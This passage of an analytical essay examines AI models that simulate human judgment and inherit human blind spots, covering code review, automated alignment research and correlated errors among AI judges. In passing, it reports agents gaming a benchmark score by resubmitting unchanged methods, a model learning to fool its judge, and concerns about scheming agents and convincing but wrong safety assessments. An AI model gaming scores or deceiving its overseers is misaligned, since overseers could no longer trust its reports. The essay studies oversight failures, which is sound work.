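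According to Mosk, Mythos Preview also looks through a program for likely weak points, tests them, and supports its report with a working attack. Anthropic did not train it specifically to do this, and attributes the ability to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. This is strong evidence against expecting a capable model to hide memory errors just because its human reviewers would miss them. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, which based the reward on two easy tests, shows that running the code isn't enough if the tests are poor.

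An attack can prove that a flaw exists, but its failure doesn't prove that the code is safe. Tests check for the kinds of flaw their makers had in mind, and one flaw can hide another. In one of Sun and colleagues' programs, a test for poorly protected login details found nothing because a missing permission check had already exposed the data. Six standard scanners, which read code without running it, missed 88 of the 90 proven flaws that Blain and Noiseux gave them, most of which involved arithmetic like that in the picture-list function.

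Other flaws depend on what the program is supposed to do. In one session in *From Preventive to Reactive*, the AI wrote a page that let any user edit anyone else's profile. The code could run without errors, and a test would catch the flaw only if somebody had written down who may edit what. Similarly, the unchecked number in the holiday program is a flaw only because the company's rules make a negative number harmful. Outdated password protection also works until someone steals the passwords, so a tester has to know to inspect how the program stores them.

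Training on test results also teaches a model to identify unsafe code better than safe code. The model can earn a reward by showing that code is unsafe, but no single run of the program can show that it is safe. Someone still has to judge whether "this code is safe" was the right answer, usually a human reviewer for questions such as who may edit a profile. A model could therefore become excellent at exposing memory errors and still approve code that lacks a permission check, because reviewers tend to overlook that flaw.

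## When would it endorse a conclusion that is convincing but wrong?

A reviewer who can't follow a piece of code may say so instead of approving it, and a faithful human simulator would repeat that doubt. If someone asked it whether there is life under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, it would answer that nobody knows, even if its own calculations had settled the matter. That answer withholds valuable information but doesn't mislead anyone. The simulator misleads people most when they are confident and wrong, because it repeats their wrong answer just as confidently.

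A blind spot is a type of case that people consistently get wrong without knowing it. A good overall record can hide one. Suppose a panel of doctors is 90% sure of each of 1,000 diagnoses and gets 900 right, so its confidence matches its overall accuracy. But 80 of the 100 mistakes involve a rare disease that looks like a common one, and the panel misses it every time. A simulator of the panel is also 90% sure of every diagnosis, including those 80, which a superhuman model might be able to recognize as wrong.

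The model will express even this much doubt only if training rewards it for doing so. With yes-or-no labels, as in the code-review example, a panel split of 60 to 40 becomes a plain yes.

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten uses a superstition to illustrate how a language model can copy people's errors. When asked what happens if you break a mirror, an early model answers that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. Alexander supposes that the advanced model would call this a superstition if asked whether it was true. The model's task is to predict how a text continues, and both of its answers do that well.

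Human feedback can easily correct this mistake, because the evaluators know that breaking a mirror doesn't bring bad luck. But if they shared the superstition, their feedback would reinforce the mistake.

Experts can also be wrong together. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, much as sound travels through air. Bowkis and colleagues cite this as an example of poor scientific judgment and write that the belief lacked supporting evidence. That seems a little harsh, since the other waves physicists knew about did need something to travel through, and that similarity made the mistake convincing. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the Earth's motion through the aether and found none, and in 1905 Einstein's special theory of relativity made the aether unnecessary. A simulator of the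 physicists of 1880 would have endorsed the aether about as confidently as they did, even if the model behind it had already derived relativity.

### Better arguments for the same mistake

An AI that strictly simulated people in 1880 would defend the aether with the arguments they used. But developers often reward a model when people approve of its whole answer, including the reasons. A superhuman model can then get more reward by supporting the mistaken answer with a better argument than any person would have found.

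The history of the aether suggests what a convincing but wrong argument might look like. In 1889 George FitzGerald proposed that objects moving through the aether shrink slightly in the direction of motion, which would explain why Michelson and Morley had failed to detect that motion. Hendrik Lorentz later had the same idea independently. Relativity kept the shrinkage but explained it without the aether. A superhuman model rewarded for defending the aether could have produced FitzGerald's defence before anyone ran the experiment, and physicists would have had less reason to reconsider when the result came in.

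Training a model to win approval leads it to endorse convincing but wrong conclusions, which pure imitation wouldn't do. Wen and colleagues saw a crude version of this when a reader accepted a wrong answer because of economic statistics the model had made up. Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false mathematical proofs among the errors of current models.

### Questions no human has considered

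Christiano and colleagues define the simulator's answer as what a human would believe after seeing a particular video and sequence of actions. This definition is fairly clear when the question is whether a diamond is on its pedestal. For a question nobody has considered, the answer also depends on which human the model simulates, how long that person thinks, and how the question is worded. The training data determine these details without anyone choosing them. If the labellers spent five minutes on each question, the model learns to predict what a person would believe after five minutes of thought.

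*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that when human values are learned by asking people questions, some ways of asking produce better answers than others because they interact differently with people's biases. For example, asking which of two options someone prefers may be less accurate than asking which they prefer in light of a certain argument. A simulator of people who had heard the argument could therefore give different answers from a simulator of people who hadn't, even though both would be faithful.

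A simulator can be confidently wrong about something nobody has thought about, because people are sometimes confident about questions that are new to them. According to relativity, a moving clock runs slow. Hardly any physicist in 1880 had wondered whether it does, but nearly all of them would have answered confidently that it doesn't.

It might seem safer to simulate an idealised human who makes no errors of reasoning. Christiano considers this in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let s be a possible course of events, P the human's probabilities for such courses, and O(s) what the human would observe if s happened. Given observations ω, the idealised human answers a question q with

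HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The answer developers want is

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The primes mark the AI's own model of the world, and c translates its conclusions into human concepts. The idealised human reasons perfectly but starts from human assumptions about what could have produced the footage, and so reaches the wrong answer if those assumptions leave out the way somebody faked it. Christiano also worries that training may favour HumanAnswer because HumanAnswer does not require the model to learn c, which could be very complicated.

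Even the intended answer can leave out something important, because the translation c discards whatever human concepts can't express. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the human's doesn't, the translation preserves the fact that Alice is sick, but her illness seems to develop at random. In Christiano's more extreme example, tiny machines control the future while everything people can describe suggests that humans are in charge.

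Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem but became tentatively optimistic, because things that people can't understand matter only if they have consequences that people can understand. If the machines biased apparently random events in people's brains so that people chose to make more paperclips, an honest model could report the bias without explaining the machines. A human simulator would report only chance, since that is all a person would see.

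### When AI does the safety research

A convincing mistake could do the most damage if it were about the safety of a powerful AI. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examined a plan to let AI agents do more and more of the research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want. Each generation of agents would help study the next. Every round would end with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment was good enough, developers would deploy that agent and use it to study its successor.

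Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents that aren't scheming to sabotage the research could produce a convincing assessment that is catastrophically wrong.

Experts can agree on whether a proof is correct, but they may disagree about what an experiment implies. Some matters of judgment are still easy, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria and "for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

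Alignment research involves many such tasks, because nobody can safely release a dangerous AI to see what it does. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply. They also have to combine many findings. If ten papers suggest that an agent is safe, but all ten are based on the same mistaken theory of how agents behave, researchers who combine the results will be too confident that the agent is safe, even if every experiment was sound.

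Bowkis and colleagues argue that an agent that learns from flawed human judgments will make the same mistakes, and that reviewers with the same flaw will tend to approve them. A human simulator is such an agent. They also give reasons why AI research might contain more hidden errors than human research, but most of these don't involve imitation.

| Cause of hidden errors | Example | Does it come from imitating people? |
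|---|---|---|
| Flawed judgments in training | Evaluators overrate a kind of honesty test, so the agent does too | Yes |
| Optimisation pressure | Training removes the mistakes reviewers catch and leaves those they miss | Partly, but it also takes training or search for approval |
| Alien mistakes | An agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the AI being tested | No, a human researcher is unlikely to do this |
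| Arguments people cannot follow | A safety argument uses concepts that no human has | No, a simulator would use arguments people could have made |
| Shared weights and training | Copies of one agent make the same mistake in many papers | No, though copies of a simulator would also share human mistakes |
| Volume of research | Reviewers have too many papers to read carefully | No |

A human simulator probably wouldn't give a file such a revealing name, but it might well approve the file if another agent had written it. People can struggle to notice mistakes that no person would make, and a simulated reviewer would have the same trouble. A simulator also wouldn't invent an argument beyond human understanding, but it could be asked to assess one. If human readers would admit that they couldn't follow it, so would the simulator. It would endorse a bad argument only if readers would wrongly believe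 they had understood it.

The paper predicts how errors will develop but does not measure them. It acknowledges that people can catch many of today's errors fairly easily. The best experimental support for the part of the prediction about optimisation pressure is a study by Kenton and colleagues, in which a model learned to fool its judge. However, the judge was a small language model and the tricks were crude.

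### Can trial and error correct the mistakes?

Scientists have often shared mistaken beliefs, such as physicists' belief in the aether, and science has progressed anyway because later experiments exposed the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, though they note that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. But they argue that researchers may not get a second attempt at alignment. If a mistaken assessment leads developers to deploy a dangerous AI, the catastrophe may come before anyone finds the mistake.

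*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* cites Griffin (2026) on the trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but the patient may die. A test in a petri dish is safe, but its results may not apply to people. Developers who want an AI to make money can move gradually from a virtual trading account to a real one. The intermediate steps are much less clear for a superhuman AI that might take control.

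One reader replied to Griffin that AI has so far improved rapidly but continuously, with ever smaller gaps between releases. If this continues, each model will resemble the last, and developers may discover their mistakes while the consequences are still mild. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives another reason for hope, which is that developers can still improve alignment even though they have arguably passed the point where human supervision is reliable. It predicts that further progress will take many rounds of experiments, with help from AI.

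Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how far opinion has shifted since the 2010s, when many people in the field thought they might have to solve alignment on the first try or face extinction. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

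Small steps between models make it less likely that the first error will be irreversible, but only if somebody notices the errors. A mistake in a blind spot could cause no visible trouble in ten successive models and then matter a great deal in the eleventh.

Much therefore depends on how much of alignment research people can evaluate. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that a lot of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Other parts are conceptual, where experiments and formal proofs don't help much and researchers have to rely on thinking. Carlsmith includes philosophy and futurism in this category, and thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching consensus and making progress there.

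In a discussion of *can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that this division has different track records because scientists who are right can keep gathering more direct evidence until the doubters give in, as they did over plate tectonics. The reader argued that philosophers usually can't do this, so their bad ideas survive.

Another reader thought the division too neat, because ordinary experiments also depend on conceptual judgment. This reader had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would only have reproduced both figures. They probably differed because one rested on an unstated and mistaken assumption about what the experiment measured.

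Carlsmith replied that once an AI suggests such an explanation, people can probably test it. The reader objected that a person can usually check a specific omission the model points out, but has nothing specific to check if the model answers that the analysis looks good. I find this persuasive. A human simulator would answer that nothing was missing whenever human readers would have overlooked the omission.

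### An experiment on known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on a part of alignment research that people can measure. The study, published in August, covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination, which here means making claims that a source doesn't support. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

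share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26.4% for sycophancy.

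Twenty-eight human safety researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the 39 was among the reported methods.

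Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 training examples, the trained model scored 65% on an alignment measure that covers only the ten failures. The released model scored 72%.

These results show that AI agents can already do useful alignment research when there is a good way to score it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's blog, answers Bowkis and colleagues directly with the claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The paper more cautiously contrasts benchmarks chosen in advance with open-ended human judgment, and rightly so, because people chose the benchmarks and language models graded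 many of the answers.

The choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal. In one test, the agents had a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark, which the agents had not seen, and made the model worse on a third, also unseen.

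In a longer run on a larger model, the highest-scoring method got 48 points, against 22 for the best one that passed every check. The higher-scoring method had also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers had expected this trick and set up a check that rejected it, but they couldn't have done the same for a trick they hadn't thought of.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in use. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, though each fall was within the margin of error. They also point out that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

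A human simulator might do well on the main deception benchmarks. These compare what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. For example, a model might correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, then abandon that answer when a user offers a $200 tip for telling them what they want to hear. The best method trained the model to stick to its neutral answer. But a human simulator's neutral answer is what people believe. If it gave the same answer under pressure, it would pass as honest, even on questions where people are confidently wrong.

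## Does its approval mislead people more than a human's would?

People will probably trust a model that passes as honest, and the harm from its mistakes depends partly on that trust. A human expert's approval also misleads people when the expert is wrong. A simulator's approval is worse only if people give it more weight than a colleague's, or if consulting simulators removes the differences that let one person catch what another missed.

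### Counting the same opinion twice

Suppose a reviewer has read a change to some software and is 90% sure it is safe. The reviewer then asks a model, believing that it approves 95% of safe changes and only 10% of unsafe ones. The model approves. If its opinion is independent of the reviewer's, Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives

P(safe | approval) = (0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10) ≈ 98.8%

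But a model that only repeats the reviewer's view approves every change the reviewer thinks is safe, including the unsafe ones. Its approval adds no information, so the true chance that the change is safe stays at 90%. Out of 1,000 changes like this one, the reviewer expects about 12 to be unsafe, but 100 are.

The reviewer may have accurate beliefs about the model and still misread its approval. If the reviewer approves 95% of safe changes and 10% of unsafe ones, a model that simulates the reviewer has the same rates, and testing it on past changes would confirm them. But those rates don't apply to changes the reviewer has already judged safe, because the model approves all of those.

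This can leave the reviewer worse off than having no model. Suppose a thorough test takes one hour and always finds the flaw, while an unsafe change takes 20 more hours to deal with if it is released than if it is caught beforehand. Testing is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 5%. A reviewer without a model tests all 1,000 changes, which takes 1,000 hours. One who believes the risk is 1.2% skips the tests and loses 2,000 hours to the 100 unsafe changes. The 1,000-hour difference is an example of what Amin and colleagues call the cost of misusing a report.

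Few simulators would match one person's judgments perfectly, because developers usually train a model on the judgments of many people. Suppose 60 of the 100 unsafe changes have flaws that most reviewers miss, and the other 40 got through because this reviewer overlooked flaws that most would catch. A simulator of a typical reviewer approves all 60. If it also approves 4 of the 40, and 95% of the safe changes, then 93% of what it approves is safe, so its approval is some evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than the reviewer thinks.

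A human colleague with the same training could cause the same miscalculation, so the arithmetic alone doesn't show that a simulator is worse. But people can often judge how similarly two colleagues think from their backgrounds and past disagreements. This may be much harder with a model, especially one they believe knows more than they do.

Ordinary chatbots can also echo a user who gives an opinion first. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight language models on pairs of conflicting answers to multiple-choice questions. The models accepted a rival to their own answer more often when a user proposed it in a follow-up message than when they compared the two answers side by side. They were more likely to accept the user's answer if it came with reasons, even reasons that led to a wrong conclusion, and a casual remark swayed them more than a formal critique. A reviewer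 who first explains why a change looks safe may therefore learn less from the model's approval than one who only asks whether it is safe.

### When the AI agrees

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured how often people change their answers after an AI agrees or disagrees with them. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of trials when the AI disagreed and in 0.3% when it agreed. In a separate experiment, people who saw no other opinion changed their answers in about 4% of trials. The AI's agreement apparently removed nearly all second thoughts. Some of those second thoughts would have been mistaken, so the loss may have been small in this task, but a surgeon's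 or an engineer's second thoughts could matter much more.

The AI in the main experiment was a simple human simulator, an image-recognition network trained on 5,000 judgments by 50 earlier participants. Those people judged 53% of the sets of faces to be more sad, although exactly half were. The network classified 65% that way, so it exaggerated their bias.

The next group of participants started with no overall bias, calling 49.9% of the sets more sad. While working with the network, they called 56.3% of the sets more sad, rising to 61.4% in the final block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer to the same faces. The bias didn't grow this way when people saw other people's answers instead.

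Glickman and Sharot retrained the network on different labels to find out why it exaggerated. In the table, bias is the percentage of "more sad" answers minus 50.

| Labels the network learned from | Share of labels that were right | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| True answers with a slight bias added | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's judgments | 63% | 3 | 15 |
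| Random answers with a slight bias | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The network exaggerated the bias more as the labels got noisier. Like the simulated code reviewer, it favoured the more common answer when it couldn't predict a person's, and with random labels it gave that answer every time. The table also shows that a simulator can be more biased than the people it learned from. Training on people's judgments made the network much less accurate too. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 96% after training on true answers.

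Trust in AI accounted for part of the effect on people. Participants' bias grew most when the answers came from an AI and they knew it. It grew less when the researchers described the network as another person, or described real people's answers as an AI's. Both the network's consistent answers and its reputation therefore seem to have mattered.

Judging faces seen for half a second is an unusual task, since people have little other information to use. But *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports a similar result for social stereotypes. People's bias grew when they worked with a simulated AI that shared it. This held in several samples of adults, though all were English-speaking and the images showed only White men and women.

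### Do people trust AI more than other people?

People often overestimate how accurate AI is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was correct from its explanation. On multiple-choice questions, they were generally too confident in the answers. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60 on the same scale as the tampering detectors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' own internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78.

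Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. People also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and 82% of their answers matched the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all far weaker than current ones. Trusting a current model more would often be reasonable, which is one reason a simulator's mistakes are hard to guard against.

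When phrases such as "I am not sure" matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth, although their own answers were no more accurate. This remedy would probably not work for a human simulator, which sounds as sure of people's mistakes as they are.

None of this shows that people trust AI more than they trust each other. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They recruited 1,242 people online, most of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others exchanged messages with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human partners earned money when they persuaded the quiz taker. The quiz takers knew that their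 partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

| Persuader | Quiz accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Quiz accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Overall, people chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human was arguing. Claude helped people more than the humans did when it argued for the right answer, but it also misled them more when it argued for a wrong one. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was clearly more persuasive than the earlier human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers.

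Nobody told the quiz takers whether their partner was a human or an AI, so the difference probably came mostly from how Claude wrote. It averaged about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, and used more words such as "completely" and "totally", which were associated with greater success. A model trained to win approval for its whole answer would probably have the same advantage, but a simulator that reproduced reviewers' short remarks might not.

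Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. People seemed to notice when it was unreliable. After they had firmly stuck to the right answer when Claude argued for a wrong one, they accepted 60.5% of its later answers, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

That reaction offers little protection against errors in a blind spot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers instructed the adviser to argue for particular answers, so that its early advice was always right, right half the time or always wrong. People who learned the correct answer after each discussion later followed a reliable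 adviser 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. Those who weren't told the correct answers followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

Feedback didn't always stop people from following an unreliable adviser. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 gave some participants four wrong answers in a row, and they saw the correct answer each time. On the fifth question, 61% still accepted its answer. The researchers had chosen a question that each person had been unsure about, so some willingness to take advice was reasonable. The participants knew that the adviser was often wrong, but they thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation as instructions to mislead them.

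Jones and colleagues also compared advice from language models with advice from other participants. People followed the models 83% of the time and the other participants 65% of the time, and a good track record increased how often they followed the models more than it did for the humans. This is the best recent evidence that people give extra weight to advice from an AI. But neither this study nor the one by Liu and colleagues compared an AI with a trusted expert, which is the relevant comparison when a hospital replaces its second radiologist with a simulator.

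A simulator that only approves or rejects a plan would probably have less influence than one that discusses it. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o about politics changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

Some people trust AI too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Earlier research found it in some situations and excessive trust in others. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people still relied too little on a model when it explained its answers. It also cites findings that people followed AI against clear evidence, and that people who had AI help with medical questions checked fewer facts and did worse. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes people trusting AI advice too much in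 military simulations, where they had to decide whether to kill suspected enemies. For someone who distrusts AI, a simulator's approval does less harm than a colleague's, though that person would also ignore an honest model that had found a real danger.

General warnings may not be enough to correct excessive trust. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a warning lowered people's trust in AI as a source but did not reduce how much its specific false claims influenced their reasoning. A warning that a model repeats human opinion might work better, because it is more specific than a warning that AI makes mistakes.

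### Five reviewers or five copies

Suppose five reviewers read the same change, and each independently misses a flaw 20% of the time. The chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If a company replaces them with five copies of one simulator that misses 20% of flaws, the copies all miss the same ones, so a flaw gets past all five 20% of the time, about 600 times as often.

This exaggerates the difference, because human reviewers also miss the same flaws. Suppose one flaw in ten is obscure, and each reviewer has a 92% chance of missing an obscure flaw and a 12% chance of missing any other. A single reviewer still misses 20% of flaws overall, but the chance that all five miss a flaw is much higher than if their misses were independent.

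| Who reviews the change | Chance that a flaw gets past all five |
|---|---|
| Five independent reviewers | 0.03% |
| Five reviewers who struggle with the same obscure flaws | 6.6% |
| Five copies of a simulator that gives those reviewers' majority verdict | 10% |
| Five copies of a simulator that misses as many flaws as one reviewer | 20% |

With these more realistic reviewers, the simulators let through 1.5 to 3 times as many flaws as the people did, rather than 600 times as many. A company that had used only one reviewer would gain by switching to the simulator of the majority verdict, but a company that had used five would lose.

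The danger is greater if people count the copies as separate evidence. Suppose a manager is 90% sure that a change is safe and then gets five approvals. If the manager treats them as independent, each with the 95% and 10% rates used earlier, the manager should conclude that the change is more than 99.999% likely to be safe. But if all five only repeat the manager's own view, the figure is still 90%. Approval from several AI reviewers could likewise make people much more confident in a mistaken safety assessment of the kind Bowkis and colleagues describe.

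### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Researchers measure shared mistakes with an error correlation, which is 0 if two judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n actual ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

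In the invented example, the five human reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.36, which makes the five about as effective as two independent reviewers. This estimate is rough, because two independent reviewers would both miss a flaw 4% of the time, while all five of these reviewers miss one 6.6% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' mistakes had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9.1% of cases.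 Asking them to reason step by step made their mistakes slightly more alike.

This result is harder to apply to human simulators because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as the truth. A perfect simulator of the majority would have scored 100%, so the models' shared mistakes were failures to match human judgment rather than human blind spots. But the nine models were also worth only two votes on a test with fixed correct answers, so the finding doesn't depend on treating the majority answer as the truth.

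Newer models are more accurate but share more of their remaining mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product descriptions in online shops, combined different models and prompts into 21 judges, which together were worth only 2.6 independent judges.

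| Judges | Number | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Models from seven developers (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Models with various prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| People (Kohli) | 10 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 4.0 to 5.8 |

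The human correlations in the last row, which follow from Kohli's estimates of effective votes, suggest that people share mistakes too, though much less than models do. Kohli drew ten labels at a time from the pooled answers of the 100 people, so the estimates don't reflect any extra mistakes shared by reviewers who trained together or work on the same team. Five engineers from one company may share more mistakes than these figures suggest, which would bring them closer to the models.

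The correlation of 0.56 may also be somewhat too high. When judges are right more than 90% of the time, a few wrong reference answers can account for much of the apparent shared error. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong and every judge gives the true answer on those questions. If each judge appears to err 8% of the time and their real mistakes are independent, the correlation would still be about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling errors barely changed their estimate for the ten smaller models, but those models made many more mistakes of their own.

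Choosing models that differ in ability helped more than choosing models from different companies. In the same study, the correlation between a leading model and a smaller open one was 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because judges that are more independent can also be less accurate. Correlated judges can still be useful, and the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did better together than any did alone.

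Counting votes as if they were independent can mislead researchers too. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 examples and had the ten smaller models compare two sets of responses. In 28% of the samples from one category, a statistical test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, while a test that allowed for shared mistakes did not.

### When one model checks another

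A checker is most likely to miss a mistake when it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, against 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

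Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so they subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The models' mistakes were more alike in the more capable groups. Mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the trend.

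Both papers tested how shared mistakes affect a model's judgment of other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, because the judge marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family to be correct, compared with 67% for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

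Shared mistakes also matter when separate organisations use similar models. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers use the same model to rank the same applicants, three-quarters of the applicants get no interviews. If the employers rank them at random, almost everyone gets at least one. When each employer used a model picked at random from those in the study, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, and the paper cites an argument that applicants can benefit on average when employers agree, because those who get offers have more choice. But an applicant whom one recruiter misjudges can usually try another, and this helps less if every recruiter uses a simulator that makes the same mistake.

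These experiments used ordinary language models, not models known to simulate people. Simulators of the same human experts would probably share even more mistakes, so buying them from different companies would add little protection.

A simulator may also be a poor judge of a model that knows more than people do. Kim and colleagues found that their judges underestimated models more accurate than the judges were, because a judge that gets a question wrong can't credit the right answer. A simulator of physicists in 1880, for example, would have marked down a model that had worked out relativity.

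## Can a human simulator be used safely?

People can avoid some of the harms of a human simulator by using it only for what it does well. For example, a simulator of physicists in 1880 would be excellent for learning what physicists thought then, but poor for evaluating new physics. People can also limit what a machine may do with the simulator's approval.

### Labelling answers as opinion

Developers could present each answer as a forecast of human opinion. A code reviewer would then read "about 80% of experienced reviewers would approve this change" instead of "this change is safe". A reviewer who understands the forecast is less likely to count the same opinion twice, and can see disagreement that a plain yes would hide. Labelling answers this way is easy, though it makes the product somewhat less appealing.

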